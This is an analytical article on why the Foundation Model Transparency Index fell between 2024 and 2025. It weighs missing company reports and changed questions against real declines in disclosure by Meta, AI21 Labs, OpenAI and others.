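The scores of the seven panel members that submitted reports in both years fell by an average of only 1.9 points. Mistral and Anthropic, the two that stopped submitting reports, account for 42 of the panel's net loss of 55 points.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that facts companies first published through the index added 14.2 points to the average score in 2024. A company that doesn't submit a report might therefore score lower by about that much.

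The second estimate uses the gap between the two groups in 2025. Companies that submitted reports averaged 54.1, while the others averaged 25.0. Some of the gap exists because companies that refuse to submit reports are also more secretive in general. To allow for this, Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six questions that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights. The companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, or about three-quarters as many. If the others had earned three-quarters as many points on the whole index, they would have averaged about 41. By this estimate, not submitting a report lowers a company's score by about 16 points, although the adjustment is weak because it rests on only six questions.

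If the two missing reports lowered Mistral's and Anthropic's scores by 14 to 16 points each, they would explain a little over 3 points of the panel's 6-point fall. With reports, Mistral would still have dropped by more than 20 points, and Anthropic would have gained about 10. But Anthropic's missing report probably lowered its score by less than 14 to 16 points, because its staff worked extensively with the researchers on their draft. Anthropic also told the researchers that it was deliberately withholding the answers to 27 questions, so writing its own report wouldn't have earned those points.

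Part of Mistral's fall comes from the choice of model. For the 2024 edition, Mistral chose Mistral 7B as its flagship, and anyone can download that model's weights. The 2025 edition covered Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral earned 15 points for disclosing what goes into its model in 2024 and none in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that companies allowed to choose might pick their most transparent model. Users of Mistral's leading model know less about it than users of Mistral 7B did, but the company may not have become more secretive about any one model.

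A missing report can make a company less transparent as well as harder to measure, because the public never learns the facts that the company would have disclosed only there. The researchers miss some public information in their searches, but in 2025 they also used an AI agent, which found extra material on 17 questions for Mistral and 13 for Anthropic. Much of what the final scores left out was therefore probably not public.

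The fall in participation is itself evidence of reduced openness. According to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, and only 30% in 2025. The researchers contacted different companies each year, so this comparison also needs a matched panel. Of the 14 companies they name as contacted in both years, 11 submitted reports in 2024 (79%) and seven in 2025 (50%). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI stopped submitting, and the three companies that hadn't submitted in 2024 didn't do so in 2025 either.

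This drop doesn't depend on the researchers' scoring. A company that won't take the time to answer has become less willing to inform the public, even though the new questions might have taken more work and one company said its team was too busy.

### Were the new questions harder?

Wan and colleagues deliberately made several old questions stricter in 2025 and added others that few companies could answer. Companies earned 89% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025. One of the four new capability questions was about how far a model's training data overlaps with its tests, and no company earned the point. Only two companies published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat their capability tests. Yet 12 of the 13 published test results, so most of the fall in scores probably comes from the change in questions.

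Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies had to list only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. The researchers kept only one of the old questions about the models' impact, and the share of points earned in that area rose from 15% to 29%, even though the newcomers did badly. The new questions probably lowered scores overall, but the published results don't show by how much.

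Scores for the seven companies that submitted reports twice fell by an average of only 1.9 points, which puts a rough limit on the combined effect of changes in practices and questions. If the new questions lowered their scores by 5 points on average, better practices must have raised them by about 3. But IBM and Writer would account for all of that improvement. The other five companies' scores fell by an average of 12 points, so the new questions would have to be much harder to explain their whole decline.

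IBM's rise may also partly reflect the new format. For the first time, the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer to each question, and IBM copied the format almost everywhere. However, IBM also disclosed substantial new information, including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. (The Stanford centres that host the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say didn't affect the results.)

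### Why Meta's fall is more convincing

Meta submitted a report in both years, so a missing report can't explain its 29-point fall. The new questions can't easily explain it either, since the other six companies that reported both years faced the same questions and had a median change of −4 points. Meta lost points in all three parts of the index: 8 for what goes into the model, 13 for the model itself and 8 for its use.

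Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the index's researchers, points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but published no such list for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training and their objectives.

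It is less clear when Meta became more secretive. Its 2024 score was for Llama 2, which the researchers had already scored in 2023, so the comparison is between a model from 2023 and one from 2025, and the change could have happened at any point in between. The same applies to OpenAI, whose 2024 score was for GPT-4. OpenAI explained in GPT-4's system card how it detected misuse, warned users and suspended accounts, but it wrote much less about enforcement in the card for o3.

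Some of the losses that Wan and colleagues list are minor. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025, but its partnership with Microsoft is well known. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave 7.38 million hours of H100 time but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial step backwards. But chip-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating training compute. At 30% to 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Meta's figure implies between 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the Llama 4 models together.

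### What AI21 Labs stopped disclosing

AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company withholding facts it had once been willing to publish.

| Fact | Jurassic-2, in the 2024 report | Jamba 1.6, in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP | Not disclosed |
| Energy | 570,000–760,000 kWh | Not disclosed |
| Carbon emissions | 200–300 tonnes | Not disclosed |
| Training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
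| Chips | 768 A100s and 2,048 TPUs | "About 1,500 processors", with an approximate split |
| Model weights | Closed | Anyone can download them |

(Wan and colleagues print the carbon figure as 2–300 tonnes, but the 2024 paper gives 200–300, which fits the energy use much better.)

A change in the questions can't explain these gaps, because both editions covered compute, energy and carbon, and AI21 wrote its own report both times. AI21's flagship model did change, from Jurassic-2 to Jamba. The company never retracted its Jurassic-2 figures, but for Jamba its report referred instead to its suppliers' sustainability programmes.

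AI21 is more likely to have chosen to disclose less about Jamba than to have been unable to measure it, though the company hasn't confirmed this. Jamba may have been harder to measure because AI21 trained it on three types of chip, but AI21 produced a compute figure for Jurassic-2 after using two types from different makers. It could also have earned the energy point just by naming the suppliers that held the data.

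Outsiders lost a way to check AI21's figures, as well as the figures themselves. For Jurassic-2, 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.2 trillion tokens imply about 83 billion parameters by the architecture-based formula, if the model was dense and processed each token once. Anyone who knew the model's size could have checked the figures against this estimate. Outsiders can count Jamba's parameters because its weights are public, but they can't do the same check because they have neither its training compute nor its token count.

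Such checks can find errors. In 2024 Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 A100s for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours and 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would use about 1.8 million chip-hours. Writer's chip-hour figure is probably too low by a factor of two, since it implies 80% utilisation, well above the usual range, while 1.8 million chip-hours implies a plausible 40%.

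AI21's decision fits a wider fall in disclosure about compute. Companies earned 17% of the available compute points in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Of the nine compute points, OpenAI and Anthropic earned none, Google one and Meta two. Some of the fall since 2024 comes from added questions and newly included companies, but six companies had disclosed new information about their compute use in 2024. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders estimate took the most compute.

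### Was the rise in 2024 real?

The rise from 37 to 58 the year before needs much less correction than the fall in 2025, because the questions and the standard for awarding a point stayed the same. The eight developers in both editions rose by 19 points on average, and changes in which developers were included added only about 2.

The main change was that companies wrote their own reports in 2024, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves. Without the 14.2 points from new facts, the 2024 average would have been about 44, only 7 points higher than in 2023.

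Three of the eight developers kept the same flagship model, which makes their 2023 and 2024 scores unusually easy to compare. AI21 rose by 50 points, Meta by 6 and OpenAI by 1. About half of AI21's 75 points in 2024, or roughly 37, came from newly disclosed information. The other 13 or so points of its increase presumably came from information that was already public when the 2024 process began. The researchers may have missed some of it in 2023, or AI21 may have published it between the two assessments.

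Readers gained new facts, but companies disclosed them in response to a request, and some of the facts revealed very little. The score for disclosures about the workers who label and write training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they hadn't used outside workers. Without those companies, it would have been 36%. Openness about access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

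Transparency gains that depend on a yearly request can disappear when a company stops answering. This probably explains part of the fall in 2025, and it makes 2024 a high baseline. The six companies in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the overall average as back at its 2023 level, but the average for these six was still about 7 points higher than in 2023. AI21 and Amazon account for all of that increase, since the other four fell by an average of about 6 points over the same two years.

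### The researchers' own conclusion

Wan and colleagues base their conclusion that transparency declined on more than the headline average. They also compare the nine companies individually, note that IBM and Writer improved, and look for facts that individual companies stopped disclosing. According to Stanford HAI's article, Google was also very late in publishing its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers criticized the delay. Most of the index's questions don't measure such delays, so Google's 6-point drop may understate how much its reporting worsened.

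Their conclusion is well supported for Meta, and reasonably well supported for OpenAI and for AI21's disclosures about training. It is weaker for Anthropic and Amazon, whose small declines could easily come from the new questions or, in Anthropic's case, the missing report. It doesn't hold for IBM or Writer. The article's statement that scores fell from 58 to 40 "with this change in criteria in mind" is an inadequate warning because it omits the change in which companies were scored, which had the largest effect.

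Researchers could answer more of this question by scoring the 2025 reports against the 2024 questions. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports in one place. The reports lack answers to some of the 2024 questions, but the nine unchanged questions alone would give 81 comparable pairs of answers for the panel. Wan and colleagues describe some of these pairs but publish no total.

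There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, as Exame still described the index as being in its third edition in mid-October 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU now requires a public summary and they designed the 2025 questions to match its template. If they keep those questions and scores rise only at companies that sell in the EU, that would be good evidence that the law caused the increase. If they rewrite the questions again, they should score at least a few companies under both versions.
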